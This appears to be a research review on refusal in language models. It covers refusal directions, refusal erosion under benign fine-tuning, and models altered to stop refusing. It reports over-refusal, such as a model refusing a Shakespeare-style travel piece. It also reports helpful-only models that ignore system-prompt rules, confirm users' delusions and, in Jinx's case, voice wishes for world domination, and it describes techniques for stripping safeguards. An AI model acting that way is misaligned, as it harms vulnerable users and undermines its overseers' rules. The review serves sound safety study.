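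Subtracting two averages always gives a single direction, so the method can't reveal whether there are others. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for any direction that controlled refusal both ways. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five directions, all at right angles to each other, whose mixtures also controlled refusal. In the two-number example, this would mean that the horizontal arrow, the vertical arrow and every arrow between them controlled refusal. The effect became less reliable as the number of directions grew, especially in small models.

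Directions at right angles can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. So the team added the stricter requirement that weakening one direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this requirement, though each new one had less effect on refusals. The search also showed that the averaged direction captures more than refusal. Weakening it lowered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on a truthfulness test from 61.1 to 52.8, while weakening a direction found by search lowered the score only to 56.7.

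All of these directions concern harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven sets of requests that a model might decline, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat it as a person. The study used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma, the directions for different sets were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart, so they were distinct but had a good deal in common.

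When the researchers strengthened these directions, nearly all of them made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The test requests were chosen so that each model normally refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Strengthening the direction for questions that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of the harmful requests and 97% of the harmless ones. Rates this close to 100% would be similar in any case, but harmful and harmless refusals also rose together at lower strengths. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions in Qwen, which had almost no effect.

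Joad and colleagues therefore describe refusal as a single control knob. The description fits less well for reducing refusals. When they weakened the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if to a person. In the researchers' explanation, all refusals share a core of features, and each kind adds some of its own.

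The added features mostly affect wording. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, studied requests for Gemma's system prompt, which it normally refuses by saying it is a language model. The direction for these refusals was about 75 degrees from the one for harmful requests. When the researchers strengthened the harmful-request direction, the model still refused, but words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same strength did not cause this rise. The model now answered a request for its safety guidelines by saying it would not assist in illegal activities. The test had only ten requests, but the wording shifted in all ten. This suggests that the reason a model gives for refusing is weak evidence of what triggered the refusal.

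In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested how many dimensions are needed to control refusal reliably. They tried one, two, three and five dimensions in a Llama model with 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 3 billion. One dimension was enough for safety refusals in both models, and adding more brought little improvement. The researchers then told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as comparing nuclear fission and fusion. Even five dimensions didn't control these refusals. Trying to weaken them had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen.

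Part of that contrast may come from the method, since the researchers computed the safety directions from requests alone and the others from requests together with finished answers. But they also applied the safety direction to the instructed refusals, and it barely reduced them. Refusals that come from a system prompt thus seem to work differently inside the model from those that safety training put into the weights. The 2024 result holds for the safety refusals it tested, where one direction is enough, although others also work. It does not extend to every kind of refusal.

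### Refusal in other languages

The refusal direction carries over between languages better than refusals do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated a set of English requests into 13 other languages. A direction computed from English controlled refusals in the others, as did directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai. The models still refused far less often in some languages. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, but outside English, harmful and harmless requests lay closer together inside the model, so harmful requests produced a weaker signal.

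Yoruba was the only language in that set with very few digital resources. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion weights. The separation values in the table range from −1 to 1, and higher values mean that harmful and harmless requests form clearer groups.

| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation |
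|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Strengthening the English direction cut the Belarusian figure to 1%, but cut the Bashkir and Tajik figures only to 41% and 43%. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik did not reliably control refusals in any of the languages tested, including their own. The 2025 claim of universality therefore holds for languages in which the model already refuses fairly well.

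Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, so the high compliance figures may include confused or useless answers. If a model rarely refuses requests in a community's language, it is more likely because the model processes the language too poorly for its safety training to take effect than because the developer was more permissive in that language.

### Base models refuse too

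A group that wants a model without any company's refusals might start from a base model. *How I Aligned Your Model* measured refusal rates near zero in such models, but other tests have produced much higher rates. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 refused 48% of the harmful requests in its test, while Qwen 2.5 refused 35% and an early Mistral model 16%.

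A base model produces a refusal, like any other output, because it is a likely continuation of the text. If the text looks like a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the user asks for something harmful, the assistant's next line will often be an apology and a refusal. The model can learn this pattern in pretraining because the web now contains many chatbot answers, including refusals, and developers may also add question-and-answer examples to the data.

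The rate therefore depends heavily on how a request is presented. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) changed only the first words of a base OLMo model's answers. When the answers began with an apology, the model refused both harmful and harmless requests, including a question about stopping a Python program. With another opening word, the model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of unsafe requests, but only 0.2% when the word's punctuation and spacing were changed. This sensitivity may help explain why published refusal rates for base models disagree so much.

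Fine-tuning seems to strengthen refusal mechanisms that the base model already has. Joad and colleagues cite earlier work in which refusal directions from chat models also affected the corresponding base models. Yu and colleagues found a set of less than 1% of a base model's weights that produces its refusals. On its own, this set refused every harmful test request, and the model without it refused none. Separate searches of the same model found sets that had the same function but shared only 26% of their components, so the model appears to store refusal several times over.

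Some developers train for safety from the beginning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text. The share of successful attacks on the base model fell from 9.9% to 2.9%, and to 1.0% in a second version. The paper also shows how this approach can go wrong. SafeLM, a comparison model with safety measures in its pretraining, refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare on the grounds that the style was inappropriate.

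Starting from a base model avoids the developer's later refusal training, but the model may still refuse some requests. It also lacks the training that makes a model useful as an assistant. The three base models in Yu and colleagues' study complied with only 33% to 48% of another set of harmful requests. The remaining replies were refusals or text that didn't do what the user had asked.

### From a signal to its cause

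Sometimes a model declines because it doesn't have the answer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. All the questions it declined were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions about such events named a year, so a probe that predicts these refusals might only be detecting the year.

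Kazei therefore compared each probe with classifiers given only the question and basic facts about it, such as its subject. The hidden states improved the prediction by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen and 16.3 in a small Gemma model. In a small Llama model they added 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Few similar studies make this comparison, so a high probe score may reflect the wording of the requests more than anything the model has computed about them.

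Changing the signal is a stronger test, but it can mislead too. In Qwen, Kazei found three directions, 50 to 81 degrees apart, that each made most of the wrong answers begin like refusals. Only about a third of those answers continued as refusals, and the rest went on to answer the question. Supplying the opening words without changing the hidden states had the same result, so the directions seem to control how an answer begins. Pushing the hidden states the opposite way turned most refusals into made-up answers and left correct answers unchanged. So if a model has little information about a community, making it less likely to refuse questions about that community would mostly make it produce more made-up answers.

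Experiments that change a signal inside a model can show what causes refusals in the models tested. Since 2024 these have mostly been chat models with 14 billion weights or fewer, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more. The measurements can't show why a developer drew a boundary where it did, because the same direction could result from a legal requirement, a company policy, a borrowed training set or web text that nobody at the company chose. If a model deflects questions about its home country's politics, hidden states may reveal where in the computation this happens, but evidence of the developer's reasons has to come from its documents, training data or the people who worked there.

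## Experiments on refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023 that training a chat model on harmless examples can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025), a later study of the same problem, reports that its models became less safe even after training on an ordinary set of instructions and answers. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that learning to give helpful answers might work against that training, but they didn't test which explanation was right. A group that only wants a model to answer questions about the group's history could therefore change what the model refuses without noticing.

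### Which training sets weaken refusals

The most detailed test is from November 2026. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five harmless English training sets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general requests with answers, Code-Alpaca contains programming requests, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. Each LoRA run used 1,600 examples. The team did every run with three random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices made during training, which gave 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 models. They produced another 18 by training all the weights of two of the models on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca.

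Each of the 138 models then responded to 288 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. A separate language model classified each response as a refusal, a deflection, compliance or nonsense. A second model from another developer agreed with it on about 99% of the LoRA models' responses. The table gives harmful compliance in percent, averaged over the three seeds of the LoRA runs.

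| Model | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 47 | 45 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 26 | 28 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Ministral-8B | 24 | 66 | 50 | 83 | 24 | 24 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7 | 21 | 14 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1 | 23 | 38 | 9 | 28 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 17 | 19 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 19 | 15 | 19 | 2 | 1 |

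Across the first seven models, the median rise in harmful compliance was 22 points for Alpaca, 22 for Dolly and 15 for Code-Alpaca. The mathematics and medical sets mostly made little difference, but GSM8K raised OLMo's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points, so the type of data only roughly predicts the effect. Training all the weights had a larger effect than LoRA. After full training on three of the sets, Llama complied with 54% to 84% of the harmful requests, depending on the set and the seed, compared with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on the same sets.

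One possible reason for the difference between training sets is that Alpaca and Dolly show the model answering requests of every kind, while GSM8K mainly teaches it how to set out a solution. Cao and colleagues didn't test this. If this explanation is right, questions and answers about a town's history or a religion's teachings would probably affect refusals more like Dolly than GSM8K.

The seed alone can make a large difference to how often a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests. Qwen3-14B complied with 1.4% of them before training. Three versions trained on the same Code-Alpaca set with different seeds complied with 10.1%, 13.2% and 35.8%. This was the widest range among the LoRA runs, where the median range was 5 points. A test of one finished model is therefore weak evidence of how a model from another run on the same data would behave.

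These rates apply to models that answer directly. The team also tested a DeepSeek model that reasons before it answers. After training on the general sets, it nearly always skipped the reasoning, so its answers from before and after training weren't comparable. Many current models reason first, and one that a group trains on plain questions and answers may lose that ability as well as some refusals.

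### The harm signal survives

A model might comply more often because it no longer represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested this with the two signals described in the previous section, one for harmfulness at the last token of the request and one for refusal at the last token of the chat template. They trained probes on each original chat model, froze them and applied them to the fine-tuned versions. This shows whether the information is still in the same place, since a newly trained probe might find it even if it had moved.

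To measure how far apart a probe keeps the two kinds of request, the team used

$$d' = \frac{\text{average score of harmful requests} - \text{average score of harmless requests}}{\text{spread of the scores within each group}}$$

Suppose the averages are 10 and 2 and the spread is 1, so *d′* is 8. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 6 and changes nothing else, *d′* falls to 4 and the model retains half of the original separation.

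At the last token of the request, all 138 models retained between 0.97 and 1.13, including a Ministral model that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the models whose harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points retained a median of 0.38, and the others 0.87. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones there, which had stayed where they were. For example, on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 at this token in the original Llama model. It scored 0.52 after training on Alpaca, when the model gave instructions, and 1.01 after training on GSM8K, when the model refused.

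Forgetting what is harmful therefore doesn't explain the lost refusals. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and a probe can partly learn to tell the collections apart. On requests from other collections, the models with weakened refusals retained a median of 0.84 at the request and 0.46 at the end of the template.

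Over all 138 models, the rise in harmful compliance and the separation retained at the end of the template had a correlation of −0.87. This is a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose compliance rises by 2, 10, 20 and 40 points in four models, which retain 0.9, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 of their separation. Their ranks, from lowest to highest, are 1, 2, 3, 4 for the rise and 4, 2, 3, 1 for the separation retained. The differences are −3, 0, 0 and 3, their squares add up to 18, and ρ is 1 − 108 ÷ 60 = −0.8. A value of −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly opposite, so −0.87 means that models that lost more separation nearly always had larger rises in compliance.

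The correlation doesn't show that the lost separation causes the compliance. Fine-tuning also disturbs this token in ways unrelated to harm, since a probe for the length of a request lost some of its separation there too. The separation doesn't determine the compliance rate either. Some Gemma models retained less than half of it although their harmful compliance rose by at most 8 points, while Qwen3-32B retained more and its compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. But the measurement ranks several fine-tuned versions of one model quite well, and it doesn't require the model to write any answers.

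### A conflicting result for medical questions

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) reports much higher figures than Cao and colleagues for the same Llama model. After LoRA training on MedQA, the model answered 33% to 38% of harmful requests, depending on the test set, whereas Cao and colleagues' three versions answered 1.0% to 1.4%. After training on GSM8K, it answered 34% to 39% in *RefusalGuard* and 0.3% in Cao and colleagues' study.

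The choice of test requests can't explain most of this. Cao and colleagues took 520 of their 720 harmful requests from AdvBench, and Asif and Amiri report 35% on AdvBench alone after fine-tuning on MedQA.

The judging may account for some of the difference. Cao and colleagues counted a deflection as safe and had a separate label for nonsense. In Asif and Amiri's tables, successful attacks and refusals always add up to 100%, so there is no category for an answer that is neither. A model just trained on exam questions might respond to a harmful request with an option letter or an irrelevant remark, and a judge with two labels may count that as compliance. Asif and Amiri don't name the judge, but one of their tables gives a starting rate of 7% for the Llama model. That is ten times what Cao and colleagues measured, which suggests a looser standard or harder requests.

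Longer training could also matter. Cao and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, but in the same table, harmful compliance rises from 7% at the start to 17% at checkpoint 200 and 41% at checkpoint 1,000. However, Asif and Amiri don't say which data that run used, and they don't give the number of examples or the LoRA settings for the MedQA run. Some of their scores are also hard to reconcile. After MedQA training with their protective method, the model refused 96% of AdvBench requests, yet 24% of its answers were rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness.

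Other experiments support the lower figure for Llama models, though not for every model. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) trained a smaller, 3-billion-weight Llama model, which still refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K but only 49.6% after Alpaca. The refusal rate of a Qwen2.5 model of the same size fell from 95.5% to 81.0% after GSM8K. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), training without harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 11.7% to 21.3% in a Mistral model and from 2.4% to 4.7% in a Qwen model.

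The Qwen2.5 model in Heimann and Jacob's study also refused fewer harmless requests, with the rate falling from 19.8% to 7.3%. That is almost as many points as the fall in its refusals of harmful requests. The gap between the two rates, which measures how well the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, shrank only from 75.7 to 73.7 points. Most of the change was therefore a lower tendency to refuse requests of either kind, which some groups would welcome.

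### Training and testing in other languages

All five of Cao and colleagues' training sets are in English. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight other languages, including Irish, Hindi and Tagalog, and used them to fine-tune six models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. They tested each version on 440 harmful requests, in English and in the language of its training set.

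Whether harmful compliance rose or fell depended on the model. It often doubled in the 1-billion-weight Gemma model, except for Irish. It mostly fell in the smallest Qwen model, but that model also became less willing to follow harmless requests, so the training may simply have damaged it.

Testing only in English can miss a rise in harmful compliance in another language. After the team trained the 4-billion-weight Gemma model in other languages, the model generally complied with fewer harmful requests in English. But after training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The judge read machine translations of these answers, which adds some error, though probably not enough to produce a fourfold rise. As with quantised copies, a group needs to test the fine-tuned model in its own language.

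### Training on plain text

Most communities' writings are plain text, but few experiments have trained a chat model on plain text and then counted its refusals. The closest ones don't show how many refusals a model would lose after training on a congregation's writings.

*SafeCOMM* (2025) tested public telecommunications models whose developers had continued pretraining on technical standards and scientific papers. When later instruction training included no safety examples, these models gave harmful answers to close to 90% of harmful requests. But if the developers started from base models, which rarely refuse, the figure mainly shows that nobody had taught the finished models to refuse.

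Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, did start from chat models. They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on up to 250,000 web documents in each of seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Tamil. They expected this to damage the models' ability to hold a conversation, so they afterwards merged each trained model with its original. The simplest kind of merging takes a weighted average of every weight:

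$$W_{merged} = (1-\alpha)\,W_{original} + \alpha\,W_{trained}$$

With α at 0.5, each weight ends up halfway between its old and new values. The team mainly used a variant that interpolates along a curve, but reports that plain averaging worked about as well. They also restored the original weights for the chat template's markers, because the training documents did not contain those markers. The merged models followed instructions better than those from an older method. The safety tests covered truthfulness and hateful language but did not measure how many refusals survived.

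The older method avoids training the chat model at all. The group trains the base model on its texts and then adds the difference between the developer's chat and base models:

$$W_{new} = W_{base,\,trained} + (W_{chat} - W_{base})$$

The developer's refusal training is part of that difference, so at least some refusals should carry over. Computing the difference requires both versions, and some developers publish only the chat model.

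*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two versions of Llama 2's chat model, which an earlier team had adapted to law and finance by turning documents into reading exercises with questions. Both versions still refused all of the first 100 AdvBench requests when asked in the ordinary way, but the law model answered 17% of harmful questions about law and the finance model answered 8% of those about finance. This suggests that training on a body of documents doesn't have to destroy ordinary refusals, at least in Llama 2.

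Cao and colleagues' measurements give some reason to expect fine-tuning on plain text to damage refusals less than fine-tuning on questions and answers. The change they found occurs at the last marker of the chat template, and plain text has no such markers. But the same weights process every token, so training on plain text could still affect what happens at that marker.

### Keeping refusals or putting them back

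A group that wants to keep its model's refusals can include examples of them in the training set. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared several methods for keeping a model from losing earlier training. The method that best balanced safety and usefulness stores some earlier examples and replays them while the model learns the new task. It worked across three models and three tasks, and still helped when the new data contained harmful examples.

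Too many refusals in the training set can make a model refuse harmless requests too. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights refused 32–36% of ordinary harmless requests after being trained only on harmful ones. Adding an equal number of harmless requests worded like attacks reduced this to 14–17%. Compliance with harmful requests on one test set rose from 2–3% to 5–8%, still well below its level before this training.

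Archives may also contain harmful material that nobody noticed. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* found that harmful answers became more common as the share of harmful examples in the training set grew. The best automatic filter in that study missed 392 of 1,500 harmful questions, so filtering helps but does not replace testing the finished model.

Other methods restrict what training can change. Asif and Amiri's method freezes the original weights and trains small additions that adjust the hidden states. It penalises adjustments along the directions associated with refusal:

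$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\,\lVert P\,\Delta h\rVert^2$$

Here Δ*h* is the adjustment to a hidden state, *P* keeps only the part of that adjustment along the refusal directions, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, harmful compliance in their MedQA experiment was 4% to 5%, versus 33% to 38% with ordinary LoRA, and accuracy on the medical questions was 77.5% versus 79.2%. They didn't report false refusals, so the model may also have become more reluctant to answer harmless requests.

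Heimann and Jacob changed how much each part of a training example counts. In GSM8K, the final answer makes up about 5% of the text the model learns to write, and the worked solution makes up the rest. When both parts had equal weight, the Qwen2.5 model refused 85.7% of harmful requests instead of 81.0%, with almost the same accuracy in mathematics. False refusals rose from 7.3% to 10.2%, still about half the original rate. The method suits short facts inside standard wording, such as dates in parish registers, but it wouldn't suit sermons, where the group wants to teach the whole text.

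A model can also be repaired after training. Chhabra and colleagues take the refusal direction from the original chat model and strengthen it in selected weights of the fine-tuned one, mainly for inputs that resemble harmful requests. People who deliberately remove refusals do the reverse. In models adapted to finance, compliance with harmful financial requests fell from 72% to 7% for Gemma, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for Llama.

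False refusals changed by −0.8 to +1.3 points across the five models. Five other methods in the same comparison raised them by averages of 7.5 to 94 points. However, Chhabra and colleagues measured this on 1,000 ordinary instructions, so their test could miss refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous. They also adjusted their method's settings for each model, so a group would have to do its own tuning and testing.

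The choice of starting model also matters. In *Beyond Safe Data*, further fine-tuning quickly erased safe behaviour that had been trained only after pretraining, but did less damage when safety training had also been part of pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that models pretrained with safety in mind gave only marginally more harmful answers after training on GSM8K. A small group can't repeat a model's pretraining, but it can look for a model whose developer took this approach.

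### Measuring both kinds of error

A useful comparison of refusals before and after fine-tuning needs harmful requests, ordinary harmless requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. AdvBench and HarmBench are common sources of harmful requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. OR-Bench-Hard is a larger collection of harmless prompts that chat models tend to refuse.

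*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) measured how often a model refused 100 ordinary instructions and the 250 safe XSTest prompts, averaging over four randomly sampled answers to each. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 3.0% of the ordinary instructions, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, and 6.5% of the XSTest prompts, with a margin of 2.4. After one kind of harmless training, it refused 4.5% of the XSTest prompts, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

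With one answer per request, the approximate margin of error for a measured rate *p* and *n* requests is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model refuses 20% of 50 requests, the margin of error is about 11 points. With 300 requests, it is about 4.5 points. This margin accounts only for which requests were sampled, and training with a different seed can change the refusal rate by more.

Standard test sets are mostly in English, and false refusals vary widely between languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that a Llama chat model wrongly refused 5.9% of harmless test requests in Chinese but 25.0% in Amharic. An OLMo model wrongly refused 10.2% in Chinese and 47.9% in Czech. Further safety training in many languages reduced Llama's false refusal rate to zero in Amharic and from 22.0% to 4.9% in Basque, although the training excluded Basque. A community can translate some of the public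 prompts and add harmless questions from its own work that a model might mistake for harmful ones, such as questions about a violent passage of scripture or a historical massacre.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a refusal. The simplest programs look for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", but they miss deflections and work badly in languages for which nobody has compiled a list of such phrases. A language model can judge the answers instead, but the conflict over MedQA shows that results may depend heavily on its labels. People from the community can sort a few hundred answers themselves, preferably without knowing whether each came from the model before or after training.

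## Models altered to stop refusing: how common they are and how they behave

A group that wants a model without refusals may not have to alter one itself, because many people alter open-weight models to stop them refusing and publish the results. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered in one common way, up from about 600 in 2024, according to an NPR report on WYSU. New software had made the alteration much easier in the months before. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a July figure of more than 6,500, which also includes models with other labels, such as "uncensored".

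### What the counts include

The most detailed survey, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), is older. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for 18 terms that people use for altered models, such as "uncensored" and "no-filter", and removed image generators and other programs that aren't language models. On 9 September 2025, this left 8,608 repositories (the folders in which people publish models) from 1,303 accounts. They made up less than 0.5% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time.

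8,608 is higher than 6,500 because Sokhansanj used more search terms, not because the number of altered models has fallen since then. One of those terms, "role-play", also finds models trained to write fiction, which may still refuse requests. The search also misses altered models with ordinary names. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of altered models in cybercrime, calls finding them on a large scale the biggest barrier to research on them.

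Many of the repositories are also copies of one another. One account held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories (18.5%) and seems to belong to one person who converts other people's models into different file formats. The number of separate alterations must therefore be well below the number of repositories. Just over half of the repositories were versions of Meta's Llama, but Qwen's share rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards.

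Download figures can't show how many people use these models. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, while a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people made the downloads. A rented server that is wiped daily may download the same model every day, and copies shared on a memory stick aren't counted. Files marked as quantised, which suit home computers best, made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads.

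Hosting services also provide little evidence of how much people use these models. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter. Most use is probably on private machines, where neither the developer nor Hugging Face can see it.

### How often altered models comply

Sokhansanj also tested 20 altered models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 harmful requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and fraud. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. An earlier version of the survey, which still circulates, gives 74.1% and 18.8%, but it used a different language model to judge the replies. On a sample of 300 replies, the old judge's verdicts on compliance matched Sokhansanj's own 89.0% of the time and the new judge's 99.7%, so the later figures are more reliable.

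The 80% figure can't be taken as typical of altered models, because the selection favoured large and recent ones. The test also included only five unmodified models, so it couldn't compare each altered model with its own original. One of the five, a small DeepSeek model, raised their average by complying with 39% of the requests; the other four averaged about 14%. But the difference between altered and unmodified models is far too large for these problems to explain.

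Models labeled "uncensored" may still refuse requests. The altered models refused roughly 17% of the requests, and about 3% of their replies were errors or nonsense. Compliance with one category of harmful instructions, which included fraud, rose from almost nothing to over 75%. It rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped content. Size made no consistent difference, and a model with 14 billion weights ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones.

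Sokhansanj concludes that altered models perform about as well as the originals on harmless tasks, but the test included no harmless tasks. Few replies were garbled, which shows only that the models still produce readable text. In the Gemma experiment described earlier, weakening the refusal direction also lowered a truthfulness score.

### What else changes when a model stops refusing

Some researchers need helpful-only models, which comply with every request, because an ordinary chat model would refuse to show what dangerous things it can do. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger tested five of them in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026). Two were public: Jinx, made from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, and an altered Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion. The others were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which the public can't download. The researchers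 also trained their own helpful-only models from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, because nobody has published how most existing ones were made.

Most of the existing models complied with nearly all harmful requests, but the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 also tended to express regret after complying, calling their answers inappropriate when the user asked about them.

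A reader of the study took the regret as a sign that refusal is a superficial habit. One of the researchers thought it might equally show that the compliance was superficial, since the model returned to its old principles when pressed. Both agreed that a model's sense of right and wrong may lie deeper than its habit of refusing.

The researchers also looked for signs of distress in the hidden states of their Qwen3 models. They compared answers to harmless questions, such as which houseplants are poisonous, with answers to the same questions when the user added a harmful purpose. Probes for guilt and desperation responded more strongly to the harmful versions, but less than the probe for calm. The hidden states behind the models' polite answers probably didn't contain strong negative emotions.

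Jinx, the altered Qwen3.5, and the helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5 all tended to confirm users' delusions. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a model trained not to refuse may also learn not to contradict. This matters to any group that offers a model to its members, since some of them may be ill or in distress. The model could confirm a delusion even in a conversation without a harmful request.

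Most of the models also complied with harmful requests when a system prompt instructed them to refuse, although they followed other system prompts. This is a problem for a group that wants to replace a company's rules with its own. A youth club might download an altered model to avoid false refusals and then instruct it not to help anyone buy drugs. The model would probably help anyway, because the alteration damaged its ability to refuse, no matter who sets the rules.

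Helpful-only models were also often less warm. In one test, the user mentioned a bereavement or breakup and then asked about something else. Ordinary chat models almost always expressed sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models just answered. Asking for compassion in the system prompt partly restored the sympathy.

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning in general causes these problems by replacing the examples of harmful compliance with the same amount of harmless data. Harmful compliance stayed low and no severe misbehaviour appeared, so the examples of compliance were an important cause.

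Starting from a base model didn't avoid the problems. Base models trained only on harmless mathematics conversations learnt to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests. This fits the evidence that base models pick up refusals from their pretraining text. Training base models to comply often led to more misbehaviour than giving finished chat models the same training.

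### Answers about China

Qwen models avoid some political subjects, and removing their refusals doesn't make their answers neutral. One of the researchers posted figures for questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The table shows the percentage of these questions on which each model refused or answered from the party's point of view when it reasoned before answering.

| Model | Refused | Gave the party's view | Total |
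|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, unmodified | 21.0 | 72.5 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3.5, altered | 0.0 | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| Jinx (from Qwen3) | 5.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, helpful-only | 0.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, helpful-only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The altered Qwen3.5 no longer refused any of the questions, but it gave the party's view more often than before, so the combined share of refusals and answers giving the party's view hardly changed. Without reasoning, that share fell from 99.5% to 91.5%. The answers played down human rights concerns and criticism of China, especially when the question was in Chinese. Jinx did better, but no figure is available for its original model, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the alteration.

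A user who gets a refusal at least knows that the model is avoiding a subject. A human rights group that tested an altered model only for refusals would conclude that the censorship was gone, when the model had become more likely to give the government's account.

Other alterations had more effect. The Qwen models that Khursheed and colleagues trained themselves refused fewer of these questions. Some also gave fewer answers from the party's point of view, even in Chinese, although this additional training was all in English. Training can therefore reduce the slant, but a group has to read a model's answers to find out whether it remains.

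### Emergent misalignment

Some helpful-only models misbehave even when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Jinx's answers to eight open-ended questions included suggestions of dangerous or criminal actions and wishes for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave such answers much less often, and when it did, they usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

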